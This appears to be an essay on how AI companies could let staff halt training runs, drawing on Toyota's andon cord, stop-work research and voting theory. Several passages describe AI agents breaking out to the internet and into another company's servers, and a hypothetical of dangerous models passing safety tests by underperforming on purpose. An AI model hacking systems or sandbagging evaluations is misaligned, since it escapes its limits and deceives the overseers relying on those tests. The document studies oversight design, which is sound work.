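The best-known halt of this kind is the andon cord, a rope above Toyota's assembly lines that any worker who notices a problem can pull. The team leader then has some time to fix the problem before the line stops, according to the company's reply to a reader in Toyota UK's *Andon*. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an automatic stop to production, and Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a pull can stop the whole factory. Toyota has encouraged the impression that the halt is automatic, since the main text of *Andon* describes it that way.

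The manufacturing consultant Mark Graban describes the mechanism in Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), drawing on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier. When a worker pulls the cord, an alarm sounds and a yellow light turns on, but the line keeps moving towards a fixed position where one full cycle of work ends. This gives the team leader between 5 and 30 seconds to reach the worker and help. If they solve the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. Otherwise it stops at the fixed position, so that nobody along the line has to break off halfway through a task.

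Even then, only one segment of the line stops. The rest of the plant keeps going by using small stocks of partly built cars kept between the segments, which provide about ten minutes of work at most.

Workers pull the cord often. *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, BBC, 2007) reports that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled it 2,000 times a week. One of them, Laura Wilshire, pulled it over a badly fitted seatbelt, and five colleagues came and found the cause. Gemba Academy, a training firm, relays a much higher figure from Toyota's virtual tour of its Kentucky operation, 5,000 pulls a day on a line building 2,000 vehicles. The two counts may come from different years or use different definitions. *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (Graban, Lean Blog, 2012) describes workers at a Toyota plant in Japan pulling cords almost constantly, while the line stopped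 only once during Graban's visit. That plant had about one team leader for every eight workers.

Ford installed similar cords at a new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, but Schifferes reported for the BBC that workers there pulled them only twice a week. He blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Liker told Graban that Ford had created team leaders to answer the pulls, as Toyota does, but its finance department compared the plant with a sister plant without them and warned that the role might have to go. Ford later eliminated it. Liker thinks the system would have worked with more time, but he cannot prove it.

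For an AI company, the team leaders who answer the cord are probably a more useful model than the cord itself. Liker and Meier advise against installing cords until someone is free to answer them. Graban has seen hospitals set up a "stop the line" scheme for patient safety and route the calls to an email inbox or a phone that sometimes went to voicemail. Understaffing can also leave calls unanswered. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) cites a single anonymous review from 2019, in which a worker at Hino, a truck maker in the Toyota group, wrote that team leaders were usually covering somebody else's station and could not respond. An AI company could easily make the same mistake by choosing a contact who is also trying to finish the training run.

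Toyota's short delay would suit only some AI work. Engineers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they can often wait for the next save and lose almost nothing by stopping there. An agent breaking into another company's servers has no such convenient stopping point.

### Why workers leave the power unused

Many employers in dangerous industries give staff stop-work authority, a written right to halt any task they think is unsafe. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that US regulations provide for it on offshore installations. But workers with this authority often hesitate to use it.

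Experts interviewed for Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* named peer pressure and fear of angering supervisors as the main obstacles to stopping work. Some workers also assume that their colleagues know something they do not. A practitioner quoted by SHRM, a human resources association, listed being new to the job or the crew among the reasons workers give for holding back. At an AI company, a new engineer who sees something strange in the logs might likewise say nothing, assuming that the senior researchers have already looked into it.

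People can have good reason to fear raising safety concerns. Workers quoted in *A qualitative investigation of Hispanic construction worker perspectives* expected to lose their jobs, or future work, if they complained about unsafe conditions. One had worked for three days with an injured hand because a supervisor threatened to replace him. AI researchers can find another job far more easily than these workers could, but they could still lose promotions and friendships.

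Graban argues in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) that staying silent can be rational. A worker who pulls the cord to stop the line faces immediate consequences under their own name, while the consequences of a missed defect come later and fall on somebody else. An engineer deciding whether to interrupt a training run faces the same imbalance.

Employers often respond with training in assertiveness. Hastings-Woodhouse favours broad authority to raise concerns partly because of the airline industry's crew resource management courses, which teach junior crew to challenge a captain. The evidence for these courses is weaker than their reputation suggests. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reviews earlier research, which found that some courses made people more willing to challenge superiors during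 exercises. But researchers had not found that the training as a whole improved safety, in aviation or elsewhere.

For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018), Weber, MacGregor and colleagues held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that stopping work depends on the circumstances of the job as well as on a worker's courage. In a later study by Havinga and colleagues, one researcher spent three months observing work at a water company and rode along with six repair crews.

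These crews stopped work often and treated it as routine. In almost half the cases observed, operators working alone handed at least part of the job to another crew, for instance because that crew had better tools or more people, or because their own shift was about to end. They did not have to justify the decision to anyone. One operator said that stopping when you felt unsafe was "actually how we do things", unlike the company's official slogan about zero harm.

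Written procedures had much less influence. Five of the six crews said at least one item on that day's safety checklists was impossible to follow. The researcher saw only one checklist requirement lead to a halt, when a repair inside a rail corridor needed a safety observer, whom the company could arrange. Crews ignored requirements that no other crew could have met either, because handing over the job would not have made it safer.

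The study covers one company and counts as a "stop" any job that a crew did not finish as planned, so many of the stops were about convenience rather than danger. It is also easier for a crew to turn down a job on a leaking pipe than for an engineer to halt a run that hundreds of colleagues are waiting for. Still, the study suggests a practical measure beyond pledges and training courses. An AI company could keep low-risk jobs queued for the computers that a halt leaves idle, and have a more secure sandbox ready for the suspended work. An engineer could then propose another way to get the job done instead of just stopping it.

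### Asking for objections, and reviewing them

A worker who pulls a cord has to interrupt everyone else. In the poll before a rocket launch, every controller is expected to answer, so one with doubts does not have to find the right moment to speak. A single "no-go" is enough to hold the rocket. An AI company could hold such a poll before starting its largest training run or releasing a model, when waiting would still disrupt little. A poll would be less useful in the middle of the night, when only one person is watching the logs.

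There is little evidence of how well the poll works. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the memoir of Gene Kranz, a NASA flight director, as an illustration, not as proof that the method would transfer to AI. A formal right to object can also fail if managers pressure people to drop an objection before the poll, as they did the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for disagreements that last longer, called the differing professional opinions process. An employee who believes the agency is making a technical mistake can submit a case to a panel of three. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the panellists should ideally have relevant expertise and work outside the employee's chain of command. A surrogate can argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous, and the employee can appeal the panel's decision.

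Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with channels that only report dissent, which make leaders aware of an objection but barely oblige them to respond. The staff channels that OpenAI and Anthropic describe publicly look more like reporting channels. A review panel would be useful to an AI company after the first hours of a halt, when the engineer and the managers have both seen the evidence and still disagree.

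The process has protected people less well than its design suggests. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that fear of retaliation has often deterred government employees from using dissent channels, and that retaliation has sometimes followed even though most agencies forbid it. This evidence covers dissent channels in general, and Hastings-Woodhouse does not report how often the nuclear panels side with the employee. The process is therefore a good model for hearing objections, but it does not ensure that objectors will win or go unpunished.

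### Sabotage, false alarms and reprisals

A provisional halt gives a lot of power to people whom the company has not chosen for their judgement. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could use it to sabotage the project while claiming to be concerned about safety. The main protection is that a halt longer than an hour needs senior approval. A company could also bar anyone from halting the same run twice on the same evidence. A halt would also be an odd choice for a saboteur, because it immediately draws attention to the person who ordered it, and an engineer with access to a training run could do more damage by quietly corrupting it.

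Sincere employees could be harder to deal with, because if dozens of them think the whole project is reckless, they could take turns ordering halts until the run is effectively shut down. Instead of restarting the run every hour, the company could send any second halt on the same grounds straight to the board, which would then have to confront the disagreement.

False stops would be common if staff used the power as freely as they should. If 200 engineers can halt the main run, and each does so wrongly once every two years, the company will have 100 false stops a year. These would take up just over 1% of its running time if each lasted an hour, and 27% if each lasted a day. Management can therefore tolerate many false alarms if someone qualified responds quickly to each one.

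Responding to every call takes staff and patience. Reviewers at Anthropic had already dismissed correct warnings from monitoring software as false, and a contact who takes several mistaken calls a night might start dismissing real ones too. Toyota stabilized its production process before relying on the cord, so that workers would not be calling for help constantly. By the same logic, an AI company should fix its leaky sandboxes before it invites hundreds of engineers to report every leak.

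Setting a target for the number of halts would also be a mistake. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that frequent stops can mean either that people are vigilant or that the work is badly controlled. They would rather measure how many decisions changed after someone challenged them.

Reprisals are the most serious problem, because a few cases could be enough to keep everyone else quiet. Safety+Health cites a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping work. US federal rules protect nuclear workers who raise safety concerns, and the Supreme Court held in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980) that workers may refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury. But that ruling lets workers refuse only their own work, so an engineer could not rely on it to stop a project that might endanger the public.

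Another law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Such a danger from AI is hard to prove before anything has gone wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse relays a proposal to require only a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. A company could adopt that test in its own rules now. It would protect an engineer who halted a safe run for a sensible reason, which matters because most halts will turn out to be unnecessary.

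Anonymity can help too, though it makes abuse harder to trace. As a compromise, the contact could know who ordered the halt but withhold the name from the managers who review it, and a surrogate could argue the case. In a team of six, colleagues would probably still guess who ordered the halt.

No rule can make managers react well to a halt, and Graban thinks the test comes when a worker who has been wrong twice in a row pulls the cord again. Managers may also use the policy against the people it is meant to protect. Havinga and colleagues note that many employers ask workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which gives the employer someone to blame after an accident. A company that lets junior engineers halt a run should make clear that its executives remain responsible if nobody halts it.

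### Asking for a halt instead of ordering one

Hastings-Woodhouse offers a weaker alternative for projects where sabotage is a greater concern. Staff may only request a halt. The compliance or risk team must review the request within a short time, and work continues in the meantime.

Whether this is safe enough depends on how fast the danger develops. After OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on July 7, its agents took about a day to get back onto the internet and several more days to break into Hugging Face. A review within an hour would have been fast enough if the reviewers had made the right decision. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the immediate halt because a future AI might improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or minutes, which is speculative but which nobody has ruled out. In the fastest version of that scenario, a halt that relies on an engineer noticing the problem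 would probably also come too late.

The request may also go unanswered. If it arrives on a Friday night while the reviewer is asleep, the model keeps running, and the rules give the engineer no other way to stop it. Toyota's system handles this better because the line stops if no one solves the problem in time. An AI company could copy that by turning any request into a halt after 15 minutes unless a named reviewer rejects it and records a reason. Managers who wanted the run to continue would then have to respond in time. If an agent has already reached somebody else's computers, even 15 minutes is too long, and the engineer should be able to stop it first and explain afterwards.

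## Voting thresholds: how many must agree

After an engineer halts a training run, someone more senior has to decide whether it stays halted. If a panel decides, the company must set how many members have to vote to keep it halted. Raising that threshold reduces false stops but increases missed ones. A hypothetical panel shows how much a company can reduce one error by accepting more of the other.

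### Nine voters

Suppose nine people vote on whether to stop a training run. If the run is dangerous, each votes to stop with probability 0.7. If it is safe, each votes to stop with probability 0.2, since safe models sometimes do alarming things. Assume for now that their mistakes are independent, so one member misjudging the run doesn't make another more or less likely to misjudge it.

The company stops the run if at least *k* of the nine vote to stop. For a dangerous run, the chance of exactly *j* votes to stop is C(9, *j*) × 0.7ʲ × 0.3⁹⁻ʲ, where C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people out of nine. The chance of a stop is the sum of these chances from *j* = *k* to 9. For a safe run, 0.2 and 0.8 replace 0.7 and 0.3.

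| Votes needed to stop | Chance of stopping a dangerous run | Chance of stopping a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.998% | 87% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 26% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 9 | 4% | 0.00005% |

A simple majority of five out of nine stops most dangerous runs and lets most safe ones continue, and it does both better than any single member would. Raising the threshold to six prevents unnecessary stops in fewer than 2% of safe runs, but it increases the share of dangerous runs that continue from 10% to 27%. If stopping requires all nine votes, 96% of dangerous runs continue, even though each member recognises a dangerous run 70% of the time.

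### What the errors cost

Choosing between these thresholds also requires the prior probability that a run is dangerous and a measure of how much worse a missed stop is than a false stop. The next table assumes a prior of 10%, so 100 of every 1,000 runs that reach the panel are dangerous. It gives the total loss over 1,000 runs, counting each false stop as one unit.

| Votes needed to stop | Missed stop costs 5 units | Missed stop costs 10 units | Missed stop costs 100 units |
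|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 238 | 240 | **279** |
| 4 | 90 | **102** | 330 |
| 5 | **67** | 116 | 1,006 |
| 6 | 138 | 273 | 2,706 |

The best threshold for stopping is five votes if continuing dangerous work is 5 times as bad as stopping safe work, four votes if it is 10 times as bad, and three if it is 100 times as bad. In the earlier example it was 19 times as bad (a loss of 19 units against 1), so that company should require four votes to stop.

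There is a quicker way to find the answer, which also works for other panels. It treats each vote as a piece of evidence. A member is 3.5 times as likely to vote to stop when the run is dangerous as when it is safe (0.7 ÷ 0.2), so each vote to stop multiplies the odds of danger by 3.5. Each vote to continue multiplies them by 0.375 (0.3 ÷ 0.8). Statisticians call these factors likelihood ratios. If each of *n* voters votes to stop with probability *d* when the run is dangerous and *s* when it is safe, then after *k* votes to stop:

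odds of danger = prior odds × (*d*/*s*)ᵏ × ((1 − *d*)/(1 − *s*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The company should stop when these odds exceed the cost of a false stop divided by the cost of a missed stop.

If the prior chance of danger is 10%, it falls to 1.3% when three of nine voters vote to stop, but rises to 11% when four do and 54% when five do. Stopping on four votes is worthwhile if failing to stop when there is danger is at least about 8 times as bad as stopping when there is none. Stopping on three is worthwhile if it is at least about 75 times as bad, and a threshold of one vote makes sense only above about 6,600 times. Above about 61,000 times, the company should stop even if all nine vote to continue, so it has no reason to hold a vote.

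The rule multiplies the prior by the cost ratio, so a lower prior can cancel out a higher ratio. If only 1% of runs are dangerous, a company that regards a missed stop as 100 times worse than an unnecessary stop should require four votes instead of three. A panel that meets only after a serious alert should need fewer votes to stop a run than one that reviews every run, because it faces a higher prior.

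No AI company has published a ratio for how bad it considers a missed stop relative to a false one, and most executives would probably struggle to name one. But any voting threshold implies a range of ratios. With these voters and a 10% prior, requiring six votes to stop is the best policy only for a company that thinks a false stop is worse than a missed one.

### When everyone has seen the same test

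The nine voters did well because their errors were independent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the consequences of independence in his jury theorem of 1785. If voters judge independently, and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. Deciding by majority, 99 voters like these nine would stop more than 99.99% of dangerous runs.

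Nobody should expect this of a real panel. Secret ballots prevent members from copying one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that votes can still be wrong together because of common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared method. The members of an AI company's panel would mostly read the same test results, and many would have learned to interpret such results from the same colleagues.

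In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) assume that the truth affects jurors' votes only through the evidence they share. Adding jurors corrects individual mistakes in reading the evidence, but not the evidence itself. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, a thousand jurors will be misled as easily as twelve. As the jury grows, its chance of being right approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

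Suppose that one in five dangerous models passes its safety tests, perhaps by underperforming on purpose. When one does, each of the nine voters votes to stop with probability 0.2, as if the model were safe. When a dangerous model fails its tests, each votes to stop with probability 0.825. Averaged over all dangerous models, each member still votes to stop 70% of the time, so anyone checking the members one by one would notice no change.

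The panel gets much worse, however. With a threshold of five votes, it stops about 80% of dangerous runs instead of 90%, and a majority vote of 99 members would do no better. Lowering the threshold to three votes helps less than before, since the panel then stops only 85% of dangerous runs instead of 99.6% and still stops 26% of safe ones.

A unanimous vote is also weaker evidence of safety when members rely on the same test. When errors were independent, a unanimous vote to continue left about a 1 in 61,000 chance that the run was dangerous. With the shared test, the chance is about 1 in 46, because the most likely way for all nine members to miss a danger is for the test to miss it first. A company that considers a missed stop 100 times worse than an unnecessary one should not continue at those odds, even if nobody on its panel objects. Adding a different kind of evidence would help more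 than adding a tenth voter. For instance, some members could rely on an outside laboratory's tests, or examine the model's behaviour in use instead of its scores.

*When Consensus Acquits*, a paper on courts that may have been captured, gives another reason to be suspicious of unanimity, arguing that honest and captured judges are hardest to tell apart when they all agree. According to the paper, the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, acquitted defendants when its judges voted unanimously to convict. An AI company need not go that far, but it could treat a unanimous vote to continue as a reason to check how the members reached it.

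### When some members know more

The example also assumes that the nine voters are equally good judges. In practice, a head of security may understand a hacking test far better than a head of product does. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) derives the best way to combine votes from people of unequal skill. If a person is right with probability *p*, their vote should have the weight ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of their odds of being right. The company adds the weights of those who want to stop, subtracts the weights of those who want to continue, and adds the logarithms of the prior odds of danger and of the cost ratio. If the total is positive, it should stop.

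These weights rise steeply with skill. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, while someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so it takes six of the weaker judges to outvote the stronger one. Suppose a panel has one of the stronger judges and four of the weaker, danger and safety are equally likely, and both errors are equally bad. A simple majority of the five is right 79% of the time. Under the theorem's weights, the stronger judge always outvotes the other four, so the panel is right 90% of the time.

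Nitzan and Paroush assume that nobody abstains, errors are independent, and each person is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. The nine voters do not meet the last assumption, since they are right 70% of the time about dangerous runs and 80% of the time about safe ones. The likelihood ratios account for this difference, giving a vote to stop a weight of 1.25 and a vote to continue a weight of 0.98. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) later generalized the result in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*.

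Measuring *p* is harder, because a company will see few runs that everyone later agrees were dangerous, and a member who judges hacking tests well may be poor at judging tests about biological weapons. Executives would also argue about whose vote should count for more. A company could get some evidence by testing members on old or invented cases with known answers, but it would probably need dozens of cases per person to tell 70% accuracy from 80%. Until it has done that, equal votes are safer, and the company can take expertise into account when it chooses who sits on the panel.

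The theorem is still useful for spotting votes that should have no weight. Suppose two of the nine are so committed to the release date that they vote to continue whatever the evidence. Their votes carry no information, but because of them, stopping needs five votes from the remaining seven. The chance of stopping a dangerous run falls from 90% to 65%. Removing those two members and requiring four votes out of seven would raise it to 87%.

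### When members think about each other's votes

So far, every member has voted for what they believe. But a member who cares only about the right result may have a reason to vote differently. Their vote changes the outcome only if the other votes to stop fall exactly one short of the threshold, so a strategic member will consider what that would imply about the run.

Suppose stopping a run needs all nine votes, and one member thinks the run is safe. Their vote matters only if the other eight all vote to stop. If those eight voted sincerely, the run is about 99.9% likely to be dangerous, even after counting this member's impression that it is safe. The member should therefore vote to stop, against their own judgement.

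Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied this reasoning to juries that must be unanimous to convict. In their model, strategic voting can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, although people usually expect the unanimity requirement to protect the innocent while freeing more of the guilty. The chance of convicting an innocent defendant may even rise with the size of the jury.

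The same thing happens to the nine voters. Suppose that stopping requires unanimity, that a missed stop is five times as bad as a false one, and that members adjust how they vote until none of them could improve the result by changing alone (a Nash equilibrium). Members who think the run is dangerous always vote to stop, and those who think it is safe vote to stop about 68% of the time. The panel then stops 40% of dangerous runs and 7% of safe ones. With a threshold of five, nine members voting sincerely would stop 90% of dangerous runs and 2% of safe ones.

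A threshold of one vote distorts behaviour in the other direction. A worried member knows that their vote matters only if the other eight all want to continue. If those eight looked carefully and voted honestly, the chance of danger is only about 1 in 6,600, so the worried member has a reasonable case for saying nothing. The new engineer who assumes that senior researchers have already checked the logs reasons in much the same way. But this reasoning works only if the others did check. If everyone defers to everyone else, their silence is no evidence of safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about juries. A juror who votes against their own belief assumes that the others are voting sincerely, so jurors cannot all reason this way and be right.

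A well-chosen threshold removes the temptation to vote against one's own impression. Suppose five of nine votes are needed and wrongly continuing is five times as bad as wrongly stopping, so the company should stop if the chance of danger is above 17%. A member's vote matters only when the others are split four to four. In that case, the chance of danger is 54% if the member thinks the run is dangerous and 11% if the member thinks it is safe, so the member should vote to stop in the first case and to continue in the second.

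It is less clear how often real people calculate like this. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six people made jury-like decisions in a laboratory. When the decision had to be unanimous, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The theory predicted the groups' decisions less well. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) replied to Feddersen and Pesendorfer with a model that includes mistrials and communication among jurors. Communication before a vote can make strategic voting less likely.

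Strategic voting is a real concern on a panel of nine, and it counts against thresholds at either extreme. With a threshold of five, a single vote decides the outcome for about one dangerous run in seven. A common objection is that one vote so rarely matters that people may as well be honest, but this is more persuasive for a national election than for a small panel.

### The unilateralist's curse

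In 1859 a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia, thinking they would do little harm and provide some hunting. Many other people could have brought in rabbits but had not. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate a general problem. When several people can each take a step without the others' agreement, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. The more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one has badly overestimated the benefits, even if all of them mean well and none is biased. If each person has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the chance that at least one of *N* people takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. In one of their examples,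 *p* is about 16%, and with four people the chance is about a half.

An AI company has a strong reason not to let any one person restart a halted run. If each of the nine voters could restart it, and did so whenever they thought it was safe, 96% of dangerous runs would go ahead. Requiring all nine votes to stop a run gives the same result, because under either rule a run goes ahead if even one voter thinks it is safe.

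The curse also operates between companies, so a good voting rule inside one company cannot fix it. Suppose five companies consider the same dangerous training method, and each has a panel of nine that stops 90% of dangerous work. If the panels err independently, at least one company will go ahead about 41% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues show that the reverse problem arises when any one person can block a step, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. The most pessimistic person then decides, and good steps happen too rarely. With the nine voters, a one-person veto stops 87% of safe runs. Taken at face value, this is an argument against letting a single engineer halt a run.

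The unilateralist's curse is a much weaker objection to a provisional halt, which senior staff can soon end. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder when others can undo the step, though it still wastes resources. A wrong restart is harder to correct, since an agent may be inside another company's servers before anyone votes again. The company should still require several votes to keep a run halted for a month, because most of its safe work would stop if each of nine people could veto it permanently.

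Bostrom and colleagues also consider having individuals correct for the curse themselves. In their model, a person who knows that others could take the same step should demand stronger evidence before taking it, and the evidence required rises quickly with the number of people. This would be poor advice for an engineer deciding whether to halt a run, since halting does little harm and the engineer's colleagues may not have seen the logs. A majority vote corrects for the curse without asking anybody to doubt what they have seen, an arrangement Bostrom and colleagues describe as "comply in action, defy in thought". In effect, the group follows the middle opinion instead of the most extreme one.

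Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to deferring to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that nobody should. A rule of deference would have kept him quiet. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, also defends acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that lone dissenters' successes may be more memorable than their failures, and that where people are already too deferential, a tendency to act alone may bring the amount of independent action closer to the right level. The second answer fits stop-work authority, which workers so often leave unused that an AI company has little reason to worry about its engineers being too quick to act.

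### Two thirds to stop, or two thirds to continue

Companies and governments often require a supermajority, such as two thirds (six of nine voters), for important decisions. If stopping a run requires two thirds, the panel stops 73% of dangerous runs and 0.3% of safe ones. If continuing requires two thirds, four votes against are enough to keep the run stopped, so the panel stops 97.5% of dangerous runs and 8.6% of safe ones. The first rule lets through about eleven times as many dangerous runs, though both would look equally demanding in a policy document.

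Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a government AGI project uses the second kind of rule. At each of a series of checkpoints, the technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board, and the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved the next step. The suggested checkpoints are before the main training begins, after it ends, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and whenever the project gives the model access to more systems, data or computing power.

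The proposal does not specify the size of the supermajority. With nine voters, requiring two thirds to continue works best if a missed stop does about 8 to 75 times as much harm as a false one. Requiring three quarters, or seven of the nine votes, lets three people hold up the work, and works best if a missed stop does about 75 to 700 times as much harm. If the danger could be catastrophic and irreversible, three quarters is easier to defend.

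Requiring repeated votes also raises the chance of delaying a safe model. If a safe model has to pass four checkpoints with two thirds approving each time, and errors at different checkpoints are independent, the board will hold it up at least once about 30% of the time. In return, the board has several chances to catch a dangerous model, perhaps with better evidence each time. For example, the board may have no evidence about a model's safety before training but a good deal before the model gets internet access.

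Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority only for decisions that are consequential and hard to reverse, such as using a new model internally. A simple majority would be enough for lower-risk decisions, such as approving a new testing method. The lower threshold makes sense because an error that the board can reverse a week later does less harm.

Goodin and List (2003) note in *Special Majorities Rationalized* a common complaint that supermajority rules are arbitrary and favour the status quo. A company can answer the first objection by stating the downsides it weighed when choosing its threshold. Supermajority rules do favour the status quo, but at a checkpoint this favours caution because the work has already come to a natural stop.

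The choice between the two kinds of rule also arises when only two people decide. At Anthropic, those two are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company's policy has no rule for disagreements between them. If both must approve for work to continue, two people as accurate as the nine voters would stop 91% of dangerous runs and 36% of safe ones. If one approval is enough, they would stop 49% of dangerous runs and 4% of safe ones.

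### Absences, abstentions and quorum

A panel may also have to vote at a weekend, when some members can't be reached. If stopping a run takes five votes and only six of the nine members can be reached, the chance of stopping a dangerous run falls from 90% to 42%, because each absence has the same effect as a vote to continue. If the rule instead requires six votes to continue, each absence has the same effect as a vote to stop.

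When the threshold is a fixed number of votes, an abstention also always helps one side, even if the member feels unqualified and means to leave the decision to the experts. Modest expertise is not a good reason to abstain in any case. *Aggregating Information by Voting*, which models elections, finds that voters with only moderate expertise have reason to keep voting even when very many others are better informed.

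A company could instead count only the votes cast and require, say, two thirds of them, but a proportion does not reflect how much evidence the votes contain. If the chance of danger is 10% before the vote, a two-to-one vote for stopping raises it to 34% and a six-to-three vote raises it to 92%, though both are two-thirds majorities. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2002) argues for this reason that requiring a proportion is a questionable way to find the truth, and that Condorcet's model supports requiring a margin between the two sides instead. The argument assumes that voters are equally accurate about danger and safety. That is not quite true of the nine voters, but a margin is still the better guide to the strength of their evidence.

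The usual safeguard against decisions by a handful of people is a quorum, the minimum number who must take part for a vote to count. If the quorum is too high, members can veto a decision by staying away. Bostrom and colleagues mention a committee that needs every member present, where anyone can block a decision by staying at home. Absences can also block a vote when nobody intends it. If each of nine members is reachable on a given night with probability 0.8, the panel will reach a quorum of five 98% of the time, seven 74% of the time and nine only 13% of the time.

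The effect of a failed quorum depends on the default. If work continues until the panel votes to stop it, three members who want to meet a release date can prevent a quorum of seven by not responding. If work stays stopped until the panel votes to resume, the members who want to continue have a strong reason to attend. A company should therefore not require a quorum for stopping.

If a run needs votes from six of the panel's nine members to continue, however many attend, no separate quorum is necessary. If only five members can be reached, the run stays stopped. But ordinary absences would hold up a lot of safe work. If each member could be reached 80% of the time, the panel would approve a safe run at the first attempt only 58% of the time, compared with 91% at full attendance. Giving each member a deputy with the same access to the evidence would make up most of the difference.

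## Staff as voters

A company could let a panel of executives, engineers or randomly chosen employees vote on a training run, or it could ask the whole staff. A ballot of the whole staff would be a poor way to decide whether a particular run should stop. Its supporters can still make three arguments that are each partly true: employees see the evidence before the board does, the company would struggle to replace them, and many of them already worry about the work.

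### Who has seen the evidence

At any given moment, only a few employees know more about a danger than the board does. At OpenAI, one team noticed agents on the internet about two months before the company shut the models down in July 2026. Most of their colleagues had presumably seen nothing, and the on-call staff who investigated the June alert advised against a stop.

In a ballot of all staff, the few who have studied the evidence can easily lose to colleagues who are guessing. Suppose a company employs 5,000 people, and the 200 who have studied the evidence all vote to stop. The other 4,800 vote according to their general attitude to AI, and 55% of them want to continue. The company then continues by 2,640 votes to 2,360.

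The 200 could win the vote by persuading 141 colleagues, but they would have to show them what they had seen. The company may have good reasons to prevent that, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a server would also help a human attacker.

### How hard they are to replace

Some AI researchers have a great deal of bargaining power. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Maria Curi's Axios newsletter *AI's rebellion phase* (2026) describes a "small cadre" of elite researchers who challenge executives. Curi writes that any deal the companies strike with the government or one another will also have to satisfy their top scientists.

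These researchers have already changed decisions without a vote. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses leaked internal messages to describe one such dispute. The president, Greg Brockman, also abandoned plans to spend an additional $25 million on politics, which International Business Times gives as an example of the researchers' influence. In September, researchers' concerns delayed GPT-6.1 Astra.

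Being hard to replace does not make someone a good judge of danger, and a star researcher who wants to continue has as much power as one who wants to stop. A ballot would reduce star researchers' influence by giving them one vote each, like everyone else.

Staff can also lose bargaining power. Current and former staff quoted in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said Google employees now have less of it than those who helped force the company out of Project Maven, a military contract, in 2018, and blamed layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI. Automation may weaken staff further. Anthropic reported in June that its Claude models were already writing most of the code added to its codebase (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

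### What the "Pacing the Frontier" signatures mean

The best public evidence that many staff share the concern is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". There were 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total soon passed 1,200. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

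In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi relays an early count by Andrew Trask, who searched the letter's website for each company's name and took staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn profiles are an unreliable way to count staff and include people who never work on models. The organisers also seem to have focused on senior staff, and thezvi thinks far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed.

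The signatories were making a request to a government, not asking their own employers to slow down, so the table should not be read as a vote on a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party holding every company to the same rules.

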